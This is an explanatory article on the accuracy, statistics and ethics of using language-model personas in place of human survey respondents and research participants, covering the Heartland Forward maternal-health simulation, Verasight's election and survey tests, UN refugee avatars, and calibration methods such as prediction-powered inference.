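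Some of the questions were about personal experience rather than opinion. Nearly 60% of the simulated respondents answered that they or someone close to them had experienced complications in pregnancy or childbirth, rising to 67.7% in rural areas. A persona has never been pregnant and has no friends or relatives, so these answers don't describe real experiences. Heartland Forward nevertheless used the rural figure as evidence that the crisis affects rural communities more directly.

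The news site Axios covered the campaign the day it launched. *This Is What Will Ruin Public Opinion Polling for Good*, by Weatherby and Recht, points out that the story did not originally mention the simulation. The corrected version, Axios' *Olivia Walton* (2026), describes Aaru as "an AI simulation research firm" and ends with a note about the change. But it still reports that the findings show "a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses", so a reader could think that an AI company had surveyed people. The summary's figures were also for something slightly different, trust in physicians (52.6%) and nurses (52.1%) as messengers on maternal health.

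On 31 March, Axios' *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality — but Arkansas lags* (2026) reported again that 88% of Americans recognize maternal mortality as a serious issue. It attributed the figure to Heartland Forward and did not mention a simulation.

In July the same campaign commissioned a survey of real people. Axios' *Poll* (2026) reports that 77% of 1,001 registered voters said maternal health in America needed to improve, and 86% said so after hearing facts about maternal deaths. At least 80% supported 13 of the 15 policies in the survey. According to Motherly's *Maternal deaths are mostly preventable*, those policies included a full year of coverage after childbirth, the closest match to the simulated 75.7%.

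So the simulation may have been roughly right about that policy. The July survey can't confirm that, because it covered registered voters instead of all adults and nobody can compare the wording. If the voters heard the facts about maternal deaths before rating the policies, hearing them may also have raised support.

### Measuring opinion and forecasting a result

*Frontiers in Making up People* (Recht, 2026) distinguishes measuring something that already exists and can be quantified from forecasting a number that does not exist yet. Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, regards the count of ballots for a candidate as much more real than the percentage of likely voters who would choose that candidate today. Election officials will count the ballots, but nobody can count those likely voters.

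Recht, a critic of synthetic samples, has no objection to forecasting an election without talking to voters. A forecaster doesn't need to explain how a method represents the public if its predictions keep coming true. Some experts already forecast elections from the president's approval rating, economic growth and which party is in office. Recht considers language models excellent at prediction, and he cites new work by Eva Vivalt in which the models predicted the results of randomized trials published in 2026 with surprising accuracy.

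A measurement needs some account of what the number stands for. In a human survey, it stands for answers people gave to a question, but Recht points out that this doesn't settle what the answers mean. In the July survey, for example, either 77% or 86% of voters said maternal health needed to improve, depending on what they had just heard. Both figures describe real answers, and a politician would have to decide which one matters.

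Polls of people are also partly forecasts. Few people respond, so pollsters use statistical models to correct for who is missing, and Recht suspects that some could predict elections from the models alone. But interviews still add new information. If a hospital closes its maternity ward and local voters change their minds about funding, interviews the following week can record the change. A simulation can reflect it only if someone gives the model the news and the model correctly predicts how people reacted.

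Suppose a simulation predicts that a candidate for governor of Arkansas will get 54% of the vote and that 76% of Arkansans support a full year of Medicaid coverage after childbirth. If the candidate gets 51%, the first prediction was off by three points, and after several elections a buyer would know the method's usual error. There may never be a result to check the second prediction against. Axios reported in March that Arkansas was the only state that hadn't extended the coverage from 60 days to a year, and that one legislator hoped to bring back a bill in 2027. Even if legislators pass the bill, neither their vote nor a later count of the mothers who use the coverage would show how many Arkansans had supported it.

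Checking the 76% figure requires polling Arkansans, which the simulation was supposed to replace. A synthetic policy poll is therefore best understood as a forecast of what a human poll would find.

Treating such forecasts as polls also causes a statistical problem. After the maternal-health story, the polling site FiftyPlusOne announced that it would exclude every poll with simulated respondents from its averages, even if the poll also included real people. FiftyPlusOne's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) explains that averaging reduces error because different pollsters make partly different mistakes. If *m* polls each have an error with standard deviation *σ*, and the errors of any two polls have a correlation of *ρ*, then the error of their average has a standard deviation of

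$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}}$$

If five polls each have a standard deviation of 4 points, their average has a standard deviation of 1.8 points if their errors are independent and 3.8 points if the correlation between errors is 0.9. Synthetic polls are likely to have highly correlated errors because their makers use similar models and text, and sometimes the same human polls. FiftyPlusOne also fears a feedback loop in which pollsters use synthetic data and the models that produce it learn from the polls.

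### Elections as a test

Many tests of simulated voters use past elections, whose results may be in the training data. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* avoids this problem by using forecasts that the company made five weeks before the vote. Verasight sells surveys of people, so it has a commercial reason to want simulations to lose, but anyone can easily check election results.

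The team created 1,000 personas for each of 14 states with competitive races. It matched them to the 2024 election results and to national figures on party identification in 2026, then had GPT-6 Sol estimate how likely each persona was to vote for each candidate. It compared the forecasts with polling averages from the same day, using preliminary results.

| | Simulation | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
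| Typical error in the margin between the parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average error in the Republicans' favour | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners predicted correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The typical error is a root-mean-square error, which combines the average error with how much the errors vary between races:

$$\text{RMSE}^2 = \text{average error}^2 + \text{standard deviation}^2$$

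The standard deviation is √(8.3² − 5.7²) = 6.0 points for the simulation and √(6.4² − 3.8²) = 5.1 points for the polls. Much of the polls' advantage therefore came from a smaller lean toward the Republicans across all the races. Fourteen races in a single year are too few to show that the advantage would hold in other elections.

Both methods were biased in the same direction, so combining them would not have cancelled the bias. A simple average would have favoured the Republicans by 4.75 points, compared with 3.8 for the polls alone. This fits FiftyPlusOne's argument, although one election can't show how often the errors coincide.

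When Verasight compared the simulation with an election survey of voters, the simulation usually got the direction of differences between groups right but understated their size. It was least accurate for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. GPT-3 was also less accurate for independents in the study by Argyle's team.

Human polls were not a very demanding standard for simulations in 2026. *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026) found that pre-election polls got the direction of the midterms right but generally understated the Democrats' advantage. Polls can miss by far more in primaries, where candidates share a party. *All polls are models now* (Morris, 2026) describes a Wisconsin primary in which Francesca Hong led the final polling average by 20 points but lost by about one. In Minnesota's Democratic Senate primary, a final poll was off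 by about 22 points. Simulations might do no better in primaries, since party labels don't help to predict a choice between two Democrats.

Academic researchers have also tried to forecast the midterms. The forecast in *Polling Without People*, by Jonaitis and colleagues, can now be compared in the same way with the official results and with polls from the same date.

Companies that sell simulations publish more flattering results. StatSocial's *Digital Twins* gives Donald Trump 49.2% and Kamala Harris 49.1% of the vote in the 2024 presidential election. They actually received 49.9% and 48.4%, so each estimate was off by 0.7 points. Guessing 49% for each candidate would have been almost as accurate, with errors of 0.9 and 0.6 points. StatSocial's result is impressive only if the company published it before the election and was similarly accurate in races that weren't close.

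StatSocial also reports an average error of 3.3 points against published benchmarks across more than 40 studies, and says volunteer online panels are usually off by five to six points. This is a broader test, but Doudkin's study showed that matching published figures proves little. An average over many studies can also hide a large error on the new question a client cares about.

### Forecasting what a poll would find

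For most policy questions, simulated answers have to be checked against a poll of people. Verasight has compared them with its own surveys in four studies. In the first, GPT-4o mini was about four points off on approval of President Trump. But on a question about relaxing local zoning rules to build more homes, it was wrong about which side was more popular, and it produced almost no "don't know" answers. In the third, GPT-5.2 simulated 2,000 people answering 52 questions on subjects such as health care, education and technology. Its percentages differed from the survey's by an average of 14.5 points.

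For the fourth study, published in June 2026, Verasight tried to build the strongest simulation it could:

1. It drew 1,000 adult citizens from census survey records, which supplied traits such as age, race, education, income and state.
2. It added facts about the area where each person lived, such as median income and the 2020 vote.
3. It used about 15,000 earlier interviews to predict each persona's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of their own finances and main source of news.
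4. It had GPT-5.4 estimate the probability that each persona would choose each answer to 16 questions.
5. It weighted the answers to match the population.

The average error fell to 6.6 points, but it varied widely by subject. The table gives a selection.

| Question | Average error per answer option |
|---|---|
| Vote for Congress | 1.8 points |
| Approval of President Trump | 2.1 points |
| Easier immigration for high-skill workers | 4.1 points |
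| New tariffs | 5.3 points |
| Higher taxes on corporations and high earners to fund social services | 6.1 points |
| Government health insurance for all | 6.5 points |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 points |
| Deporting all undocumented immigrants | 9.2 points |
| Tax cuts or social spending | 11.0 points |

These averages can be much smaller than the error in the result a policymaker would look at. The question on deportation had three options ("support", "oppose" and "don't know"), so an average error of 9.2 points means the three errors add up to 27.6 points. If the personas chose "support" too often and "oppose" too rarely, by 13.8 points each, the gap between support and opposition would be wrong by 27.6 points. If the largest error were in "don't know", the gap could be nearly right.

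Verasight also calculated how far real polls of 1,000 people would differ from its full set of interviews by chance. The simulation's errors were almost as small as this on approval of Trump and the vote for Congress. Answers to those two questions depend almost entirely on party, ideology and past vote, all of which were in the personas' profiles. It also helped that the personas' attitudes came from the same 15,000 interviews as the percentages the simulation had to match, so the simulation started with good information about the people it was compared with.

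One instruction meant to improve the estimates may have made some of them less accurate. GPT-5.4 was told in its prompt that many Americans had never considered DC statehood, budget trade-offs or deportation policy, and that "don't know" should often be the most likely answer for people who don't follow politics. The test included questions on all three topics, and the errors were large on each. If most people do have a view on deportation, the instruction probably made that estimate worse.

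Having GPT-5.4 reason step by step reduced the average error from about 8.0 to 6.7 points. Increasing the number of personas from 500 to 5,000 only reduced it from 6.8 to 6.7, and adding a Claude model made almost no difference. Giving the personas current news made most answers worse, because each persona treated the briefing's description of the country as a whole as an instruction for how to answer. That's a serious weakness for a government that wants to know how people are reacting to something new.

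Verasight did get better results on recent events by asking the model directly for national percentages, then moving the personas' average halfway toward that estimate. It did this by adding the same amount *δ* to every persona's log-odds:

$$\log\frac{p_i'}{1-p_i'} = \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} + \delta$$

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability that persona *i* gives an answer and *p*ᵢ′ is the probability after the change. With a *δ* of 0.405, a persona with a 40% chance of supporting a policy moves to 50%, and one with a 90% chance moves to 93%. The change keeps the personas in the same order, but the national result comes partly from a direct forecast. Verasight describes all synthetic samples as predictions rather than measurements.

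The errors within parties were larger than the overall error, at 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. The simulated Democrats were not left-leaning enough and the simulated Republicans were not right-leaning enough. This might be partly because Verasight predicted party, ideology and past vote with separate models, which could have produced too many personas with unusual combinations, such as Republicans who voted for Harris.

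Pew Research Center's digital twins, by contrast, exaggerated the differences between demographic groups. Smith reports that the twins also made some answers look nearly universal. A minister who saw near-universal support for a new benefit would have no reason to prepare for opposition. Because the other simulation shrank the differences between groups, an analyst can't correct synthetic polls by always adjusting in the same direction.

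Recht asks which side of such a comparison to believe, since online survey panels have problems of their own. Pew Research Center warns that some people use AI to fake survey answers at scale, and *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* (Dimock, 2026) lists fake respondents among the difficulties pollsters faced that autumn. A careless online poll may therefore unintentionally include simulated people. This is a good reason to check the human sample, but it doesn't make the synthetic one more accurate.

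Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) found that reordering the facts about respondents in a prompt, without changing the wording, could shift a synthetic poll's overall result by ten points or more. They also found that accuracy fell substantially for less common groups such as Black Republicans. Heartland Forward's 75.7% could therefore have been rather different if Aaru had arranged the same information in another order, and the decimal place gives a false impression of precision.

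Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can't replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* describes another test, which compared simulated respondents with 996 Americans on political and consumer questions. Some simulated respondents got no information about the person, some got demographics and others got demographics plus an interview. The researchers concluded that such simulations suit exploratory work but shouldn't replace measurement. They work for Prolific, which runs a platform for surveying people and would lose business if simulations replaced surveys.

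### What governments have done with simulated opinion

Heartland Forward wanted its simulated poll to influence governments. Its president, Angie Cooper, said it was "clear now the public is ready for action". Olivia Walton, who founded its maternal health centre, told Axios that a national effort "would be less well received" than its state-led plan. Two-thirds of the simulated respondents had preferred state initiatives. The poll may not have shaped the plan, since Heartland Forward released both at the same time.

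The campaign later announced a partnership with the US Department of Health and Human Services. Axios' *Future of Health Care* reports that the work includes expanding a federal network of more than 220 hospitals and healthcare teams that try to improve care for mothers and babies. As evidence for the network, it cites a 41.5% fall in mortality over the first four years. It does not connect the partnership to the simulated poll.

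Government decisions that openly rest on a simulated public are hard to find. Officials may rarely use simulations, or they may use them without saying so or without knowing it. The maternal-health figure lost its label within 12 days of publication, and an official who read the second Axios story would have had no reason to doubt that Americans had answered the questions.

Message testing is the best-supported use of personas, provided that people have the final say. A health department with 20 draft messages could use personas to choose five and then test those on the public. The Hewitt study found that simulations can rank the effects of messages fairly well, though they exaggerate the size of those effects. In the July survey, hearing about maternal deaths raised the share of voters who wanted improvement by 9 points overall, 17 points among Trump voters and 21 points among Republican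 women. A department could check whether its personas reproduce those differences, as long as it uses a model whose training data ended before the results came out.

A government designing policy does better to simulate something it can later count. For example, Arkansas could forecast how many mothers would use a full year of Medicaid coverage, then compare the forecast with enrolment. One comparison wouldn't prove much, but a record of them would show whether the method works for similar programmes.

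Synthetic personas are poorly suited to public consultation, because officials consult people partly to learn things they don't already know, such as how far patients have to drive now that a local maternity ward has closed. A persona can describe a long drive convincingly, but it can't tell officials which ward closed last month.

Cost is a weaker argument for simulation in policy research than it first appears. Verasight puts the price of the 15,000 interviews behind its simulation at $65,000 to $70,000, or about $4.50 each. At that rate, a poll of 1,000 people would cost about $4,500. Reaching 1,000 people in a small state such as Arkansas would probably cost more, but would still be a small expense for a government deciding whether to extend health coverage.

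## Whether people can be represented without taking part

Some critics would object to replacing people with personas even if the personas were perfectly accurate. They argue that people who take part in research can influence its questions and conclusions, and that they lose this influence when personas replace them. A persona can't consent, refuse or raise a problem that nobody asked about.

Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, made this case after reviewing 16 proposals to use language models in place of human participants. Thirteen were papers or technical reports and three were commercial products. Ten favoured substitution, five had mixed views and one was critical. Fourteen mentioned faster research as a benefit, eight mentioned lower costs, eight mentioned more diverse data and six mentioned protecting participants from harm.

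Agnew and colleagues accept that better models might overcome some obstacles, such as invented facts, outdated opinions and poor coverage of minority views. But they think substitution also conflicts with three values that better models can't restore:

- Representation means keeping people's interests and views present in the work, and responding when those views change.
- Inclusion means giving people power over the work, including the power to withhold data, leave or complain.
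- Understanding depends on a researcher being able to imagine trading places with the participant.

To illustrate the last value, they imagine an alien that wanders into a laboratory and presses 2 on a seven-point scale. The researcher can't tell whether the alien was expressing a preference, which is a problem for someone studying why people prefer one website to another. But if the alien's choices had matched people's in a hundred earlier studies, a company could use them to pick a design without understanding the alien.

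Developers could improve representation by interviewing people regularly and updating the personas. Inclusion is harder to provide because it concerns who has power over the research. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) replies to Agnew and other critics that only rigorous testing can show how promising simulations are. Testing can show whether personas answer as people do, but a good result wouldn't give those people a say in the research.

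### How much say participants have

Much research that includes people also gives them little influence. *Briefing Notes for Researchers 2022* (2021), from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research, defines public involvement as research carried out "with" or "by" members of the public. A patient who helps choose the questions is involved in this sense, but one who only fills in the finished questionnaire is not. Replacing the second patient with a persona takes away much less influence than replacing the first.

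However, even people who only answer questions have some influence on the research. In *'Simulacrum of Stories'* (2024), 19 qualitative researchers interviewed GPT-4 personas about topics they had already studied with people. One researcher had assumed that ride-hailing apps gave drivers too little information, until some drivers told her they had all they needed. The personas, by contrast, tended to accept whatever a question assumed. Another researcher recalled a gig worker who clearly knew more about a topic but was reluctant to discuss it.

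A persona can sometimes refuse or raise something new. Researchers found that GPT-4 could push back when explicitly prompted to, but rarely did otherwise. Personas can also help researchers notice what they have missed. In *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* (2026), 21 qualitative researchers practised on simulated participants before fieldwork. This helped them find gaps in their questions and reconsider whom to interview, although they also saw a risk that it would hide weak questions.

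A persona lacks the standing to refuse. An ethical researcher has to accept a patient's refusal to answer, but if a persona refuses, the researcher can edit the prompt and run it again without wronging anybody.

### A hospital with a perfect simulator

A hypothetical hospital has a simulator that predicts exactly how each of its disabled patients would answer any question, including "What have we forgotten to ask?" The hospital can afford either a step-free entrance or a text-based booking system for deaf patients. The simulator shows that 60% of the disabled patients would choose the entrance, so the hospital builds it without contacting any of them.

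The hospital isn't missing any information about what its patients want. It may know more than it would have learned from a real consultation, since many patients wouldn't have replied. If consultation is only a way of collecting views, the patients have lost nothing by not being asked.

Patients represented by synthetic personas haven't made a choice. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) discusses a similar problem with patients who can no longer make decisions. It quotes the philosophers Buchanan and Brock, who wrote that advance directives, the documents in which people set out their wishes for future treatment, are "performative, not merely evidentiary". Writing one is a decision, whereas a prediction is only evidence of what somebody would decide. Similarly, a perfect election forecast would not give the predicted winner the right to take office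 without a vote.

The comparison with an election is limited because hospitals rarely let patients vote on policy. Disabled patients do usually get a chance to argue and object. They would lose that chance here, which matters because the 60% figure doesn't settle what the hospital should do. If deaf patients are missing urgent appointments because they can't phone, perhaps they should come first even though they are outnumbered. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, warn that a simulation can make this kind of political question look like a technical one. Even if a perfect simulator predicted the compromise that wheelchair users and deaf patients would reach after three meetings, they wouldn't have agreed to it and would have little reason to feel bound by it.

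The patients also lose a check on the hospital. A patient panel can ask why managers ignored its advice, or go to a newspaper. If a manager dislikes the simulator's answer and deletes it, no patient will know. The hospital could solve much of this problem by publishing the results and letting patients challenge them, but that would mean consulting patients.

The simulator could also predict whether patients mind being left out of a decision. Asking everyone about door handles would waste their time if nearly all of them would happily let the hospital choose. But if the simulator accurately predicts that most patients would object to a simulator setting access policy, that is a reason not to use it for that purpose.

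How much the patients have lost depends partly on what autonomy means. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, distinguishes sovereignty, where people make their own choices, from authenticity, where the choices fit their preferences. The perfect simulator provides only authenticity. An unconscious patient who left no instructions can no longer choose, so the case for prediction is much stronger. Funer and Hempeler cite a review in which relatives and other surrogates misjudged patients' wishes in about a third of hypothetical cases. Most of the hospital's disabled patients, however, can speak for themselves, so leaving them out is hard to justify when they disagree about a decision or when it would be difficult to reverse.

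### The United Nations University's refugee avatars

In 2025 a research centre at the United Nations University published two talking video avatars of fictional characters. "Ask Amina" plays a refugee in the Metche camp in Chad, and "Ask Abdalla" plays a commander in the Rapid Support Forces, a Sudanese paramilitary group. The avatars ran on GPT-4o mini, according to People of Color in Tech's *The UN Has Created AI-Generated Refugees* (2025), and drew on surveys, reports, news, folklore and online discussions.

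Albrecht (2025), in *Does the United Nations need agents?*, explains that Amina was meant to let aid workers ask about refugees' experiences and needs, and Abdalla was meant to let negotiators practise. He also suggests that Amina's quick answers could help persuade donors to prioritize particular groups.

Albrecht tested Amina on 20 questions based on surveys that were not in its collection, and reports that it got 16 right. An answer counted as right if it matched the most likely answer among refugees. Four of the questions show how little that can mean:

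| Question | Survey result | Amina's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have you received an education? | 77% of women had not | Yes | Wrong |
| Have you ever borrowed money? | 58% had | Yes | Right |
| Which of four hazards did you meet on your journey? | Physical assault was the most common, at 36% | Assault, extortion and illegal taxes | Right |
| What is the biggest challenge for children: education, nutrition or medical care? | 83% of children had no access to school | Education | Right |

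A single avatar can't represent the 42% who had never borrowed money. Naming three of four hazards makes it easy to include the most common one. The question about children is the most troubling, because the survey measured how many children lacked schooling, not whether refugees considered school more important than food or medicine. Parents in the camp should have a say in that priority, but in the test it was inferred from an attendance problem. Albrecht calls the experiment preliminary and urges caution about its results.

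Participants at a workshop for humanitarian practitioners, mediators and development experts were critical of the avatars. Albrecht (2025), in *The role of AI Agents in humanitarian action*, quotes one who asked why anyone would want AI versions of refugees when millions of them "can tell their stories as real human beings". Others worried that the avatars would "sanitize or downplay real human suffering". Participants did think the avatars could help aid workers examine their own assumptions before meeting refugees. Matthew Gault, who talked to the avatar Amina for 404 Media's *The UN Made AI-Generated Refugees*, found the avatars' answers "generic and stilted".

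Albrecht's main defence is that simulated answers may be better than no data where a survey is impossible. This test, however, relied on surveys that aid organizations had already done with refugees. The defence is stronger during heavy fighting or an epidemic, but conditions then change quickly, so the avatar's information is more likely to be out of date.

Albrecht recommends giving refugee-led organizations from Darfur the power to approve or change an avatar like Amina. The public could already talk to Amina, but he describes no such review of it and reports no reactions from refugees.

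Abdalla raises fewer concerns about participation, because it would mostly replace colleagues who play the commander in training exercises. Its accuracy is more doubtful, because by its third reply in a practice negotiation it called aid monitoring without soldiers a "pragmatic approach". Mediators who train with such an agreeable commander may be unprepared for a real one.

### When the alternative is asking nobody

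Defenders of simulation can reply that critics compare it with a kind of consultation that seldom happens. *Amplifying missing voices in healthcare research* (2026) introduces Panelyze, which simulates patient panels. The paper points out that "frequent flyers", articulate people from majority groups who have time to attend, often dominate real panels, and that dense documents make it hard for other members to contribute. Panelyze generates materials for real panels and discussions between personas, and it rates research plans with a score based on the UK Standards for Public Involvement.

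Three public involvement professionals and a member of the public responded in *Do Androids Dream of Lived Experience?* They don't reject AI, but they warn that it could distort or replace patients' voices and that researchers would learn less without patients to work with. Panelyze could still increase participation, because a plain summary can help a newcomer speak up at a real meeting. But a discussion between personas, however well it scores, includes no members of the public, so it isn't public involvement by NIHR's definition.

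Research with people also leaves some people out. Albrecht notes that the refugees who are allowed to join a focus group may not be those who most need aid, and that untrained interpreters can distort what people say. However, if a meeting's report records that no deaf patients attended, the hospital has a reason to find some. Adding twelve deaf personas hides their absence and may also misrepresent deaf patients.

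The strongest reply is that simulation can spare people distress. Someone who has fled a massacre shouldn't have to describe it to every agency that wants to test a questionnaire. But some people want to tell their stories. One researcher in *'Simulacrum of Stories'* interviewed students who were unhappy with remote learning during the pandemic and welcomed the chance to say so. A researcher who substitutes personas for everyone with a painful history takes that choice away. Inaccurate simulations could also cause harm. In Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Human Research Participants?*, Matt Hodgkinson of the Committee on Publication Ethics calls simulating groups such as suicidal people "incredibly risky", because false answers could influence treatment.

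Luo and colleagues propose, as a compromise, that nobody should simulate a population for policy without its participation. The people affected would help choose the scenarios and outcomes, compare the simulation with their own experience, and have a formal chance to contest the results. In the hospital, disabled patients could decide what the simulator should test and challenge its conclusions before the building work starts. This would take less of their time than answering every question. But the rule would prohibit simulation where nobody can reach the population, which is where defenders think it is most useful. Luo and colleagues also treat any disagreement between a simulation and a community's account as a failure of the simulation, although the community's members often disagree with each other.

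Designers can also use simulation without pretending to hear from anyone. *NeuroDivSim* (2026) is a tool for checking whether interfaces suit neurodivergent people, such as autistic people. Its language model describes how somebody might use the interface, rather than speaking as a neurodivergent person, and designers can inspect and change the assumptions in that description.

### Consent when the twin is a real person

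When a digital twin represents an identifiable person, researchers can ask that person for permission. Kutzner and colleagues hold that a persona should represent an identified individual only if it uses that individual's own data and the individual has consented.

Someone who consents to a two-hour interview used to build their digital twin knows what they said in it, but not what a company might ask the twin five years later. An employer with twins of its staff could ask each one whether the employee plans to resign. The employee can refuse to answer, but an accurate twin would make that refusal useless, and an inaccurate one may lead the employer to act against someone who had no plans to leave. Meaningful consent would therefore have to cover who can question the twin and about what, as well as the original interview.

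The GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, gives extra protection to data about matters such as health and political opinions, and lets people withdraw consent at any time. Withdrawal is fairly simple if a person's digital twin is a prompt containing their interview transcript, because the researcher can delete the transcript. It is much harder to remove one person's data from a model trained on many people's interviews.

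In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp and colleagues propose training a language model on a patient's own data to predict which treatment the patient would want if they became unable to decide. According to Funer and Hempeler, the data could include emails, social media posts and medical records, and patients could say which sources the model should use. A patient's emails also contain information about relatives and friends, who may not have agreed to its use. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) accepts that some of the critics' concerns have weight but argues that they don't rule out developing such a model. Funer and Hempeler would put at least as much effort into helping people record their wishes while they still can.

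Individual consent offers little protection to people whom a simulation represents only as members of a group. Luo and colleagues give the example of a simulation of immigrants that could help a government design better services or find the most effective way to deport them. Greater accuracy would make the second use more dangerous, so immigrants might have good reason to refuse consent. But if the simulation contains no data about identifiable people, the GDPR doesn't require anyone to ask for it.

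## Correcting synthetic answers with a human sample

Suppose the Ohio clinics have asked some of their patients about video appointments. They could check that the personas agree with those patients, then trust the personas on other questions. Or they could use the patients' answers to correct the personas' estimate. Hullman and colleagues call the first approach "heuristic validation" and the second "statistical calibration". They accept validated personas for exploratory work, but think a study meant to confirm a hypothesis needs calibration. David Broska, one of the four, helped develop a calibration method.

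### Why a good match is not a guarantee

Researchers who validate personas on one set of questions assume the personas will be as accurate on new ones. Hullman and colleagues draw on work by Ludwig and others to explain what would justify that assumption.

The model must not have been trained on the material used in the study. Developers of the leading proprietary models rarely publish their training data, so a researcher using one has to choose material that appeared after its training cutoff.

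The model's errors must also leave the quantity of interest unchanged, which a low average error does not ensure. The personas in the bus lane example matched overall support exactly but greatly exaggerated the gap between renters and owners. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation by Egami and others in which a model labelled 90% of items correctly. A regression on those labels was still off by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

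Checking whether personas reproduce known effects can also miss effects that appear in personas but not in people. When Cui and colleagues replicated psychology experiments with language models, the models produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

Validation supports a limited guarantee if the researcher can list every case in advance. For example, an economist could write 500 versions of a bargaining game, test the personas against people on 50 chosen at random, and estimate the personas' average accuracy on the other 450 with a known margin of error. This works even if the model has memorized some of the games. But the economist still wouldn't know which of the 450 predictions are wrong, and nobody can list every question a health service might ask.

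### How the correction works

The main correction method is prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues designed it to work with any predictive model, however poor (*Prediction-Powered Inference*, 2023). Wei and Zhu point out that, for averages, it follows the logic of a survey method that dates from at least the 1970s (*Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, 2026).

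Let *Y* be a person's answer and *f* the answer of a persona built from that person's profile. Across a whole population,

$$\text{average of } Y = \text{average of } f + \text{average of } (Y - f)$$

This is true whatever the personas answer. A researcher with *N* profiles can estimate the average of *f* cheaply by running all the personas. Estimating the average of *Y* − *f* takes a calibration sample of *n* people who have answered the question themselves. The corrected estimate is therefore

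$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i)$$

Suppose the clinics have profiles of 10,000 patients, and 57% of the personas would use video appointments. The clinics then survey 200 of these patients, chosen at random. Of the 200 people, 40% would use video, compared with 55% of their personas. The personas are 15 points too enthusiastic, so the corrected estimate is

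$$0.57 + (0.40 - 0.55) = 0.42$$

If the model's answers for everybody had been another ten points too high, the personas' figures would have been 0.67 and 0.65, and the estimate would still be 0.42.

The clinics could also have ignored the personas and reported 40%. The corrected estimate is two points higher because 57% of all the personas said yes, compared with 55% of the personas of surveyed patients. That difference suggests that the survey happened to include slightly too many patients of the kind who say no.

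How far to trust the adjustment depends on whether patients whose personas say yes are really more likely to say yes. The researcher can therefore give it a weight, *λ*:

$$\hat{\mu}_\lambda = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(\bar{f}_{\text{all}} - \bar{f}_{\text{surveyed}})$$

The bars denote averages. A weight of 0 gives the human result, 0.40, and a weight of 1 gives 0.42. The estimate is unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes. When there are very many profiles, the most precise estimate comes from

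$$\lambda = r\,\frac{\sigma_Y}{\sigma_f}$$

where *r* is the correlation between people's answers and their personas' answers, and the *σ*s are the standard deviations of the two sets of answers. In this example the standard deviations are almost equal, so the best weight is about *r*. The estimate is 0.404 if *r* is 0.2 and 0.414 if *r* is 0.7.

Giving weak personas full weight makes an estimate less precise than using the human sample alone. If the correlation between synthetic and human answers were 0.2, a weight of 1 would make the clinics' estimate about as precise as a survey of 120 people, although they had paid to survey 200.

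### When it saves money

With the best weight and very many profiles, the personas account for a share *r*² of the variation in people's answers, and the survey only has to deal with the rest. The effective sample size, meaning the number of human answers that would give the same precision, is then about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1-r^2}$$

| Correlation between people and their personas | Effective sample size with 200 people | People needed to match a survey of 1,000 |
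|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 208 | 960 |
| 0.443 | 249 | 804 |
| 0.70 | 392 | 510 |

The 0.70 figure is hypothetical. In *Funhouse Mirrors*, GPT-4.1's digital twins achieved a correlation of 0.20, even with over 500 of each person's earlier answers. Wei and Zhu report 0.443 for GPT-5 mini on self-rated health, which is unusually easy to predict from demographics.

Verasight reported a price of about $4.50 per interview. At that price, matching the precision of a 1,000-person survey would save $180 if synthetic and human answers had a correlation of 0.20, and about $2,200 if it were 0.70, before paying for the model. If each human answer required a $300 medical examination, the savings would be $12,000 and $147,000. The method therefore saves the most when human data are expensive and personas are accurate.

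Digital twins are hard to use with this method because the clinics would need 500 earlier answers from each of the 10,000 patients, not just from the 200 they surveyed. That is realistic only for an organization that already runs a large panel. Hullman and colleagues also ask whether a researcher with enough human answers to measure the model's errors reliably would be just as satisfied using those answers alone.

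### What the correction requires

The profiles have to represent the population the researcher wants to know about, as patient records or census files do. If the clinics instead had a model invent 10,000 biographies, and 65% of those personas chose video, the formula would give 0.65 + (0.40 − 0.55) = 0.50, eight points higher than the estimate from real profiles. The profiles of surveyed patients must also contain the same kinds of facts as everyone else's. If only the surveyed patients' personas include interviews, the model may make different errors for the two sets, and the errors won't cancel.

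The calibration sample has to be random, or the researcher has to weight it to correct for known differences from the population. If the clinics recruit patients through their app, they might find that 60% of those patients and 60% of their personas would use video. The correction would be zero, and the clinics would report the uncorrected 57%. Wei and Zhu warn that prediction-powered inference can't repair a survey that missed people for reasons the weights don't capture.

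People and personas should answer the same question. If the clinics used patients' answers about phone appointments to correct the personas' answers about video appointments, they would get an estimate for phone appointments. The surveyed patients' answers must also be kept out of the personas' prompts and the fine-tuning data, as in any fair test.

Even when a study meets all these conditions, "unbiased" means that its estimates would be correct on average over many possible samples. The estimate from any single sample of 200 can still be off by chance, and a very small sample may give unreliable confidence intervals.

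### Gains in practice

Broska and others call a study that combines people and simulated participants in this way a mixed-subjects design. Before the main study, a researcher can estimate how closely simulated answers correlate with human ones and what each kind costs, then work out the cheapest mix that gives the required precision. According to Hullman and colleagues, Broska's team tested the design on moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones. This raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275, equivalent to adding about 13% more human decisions.

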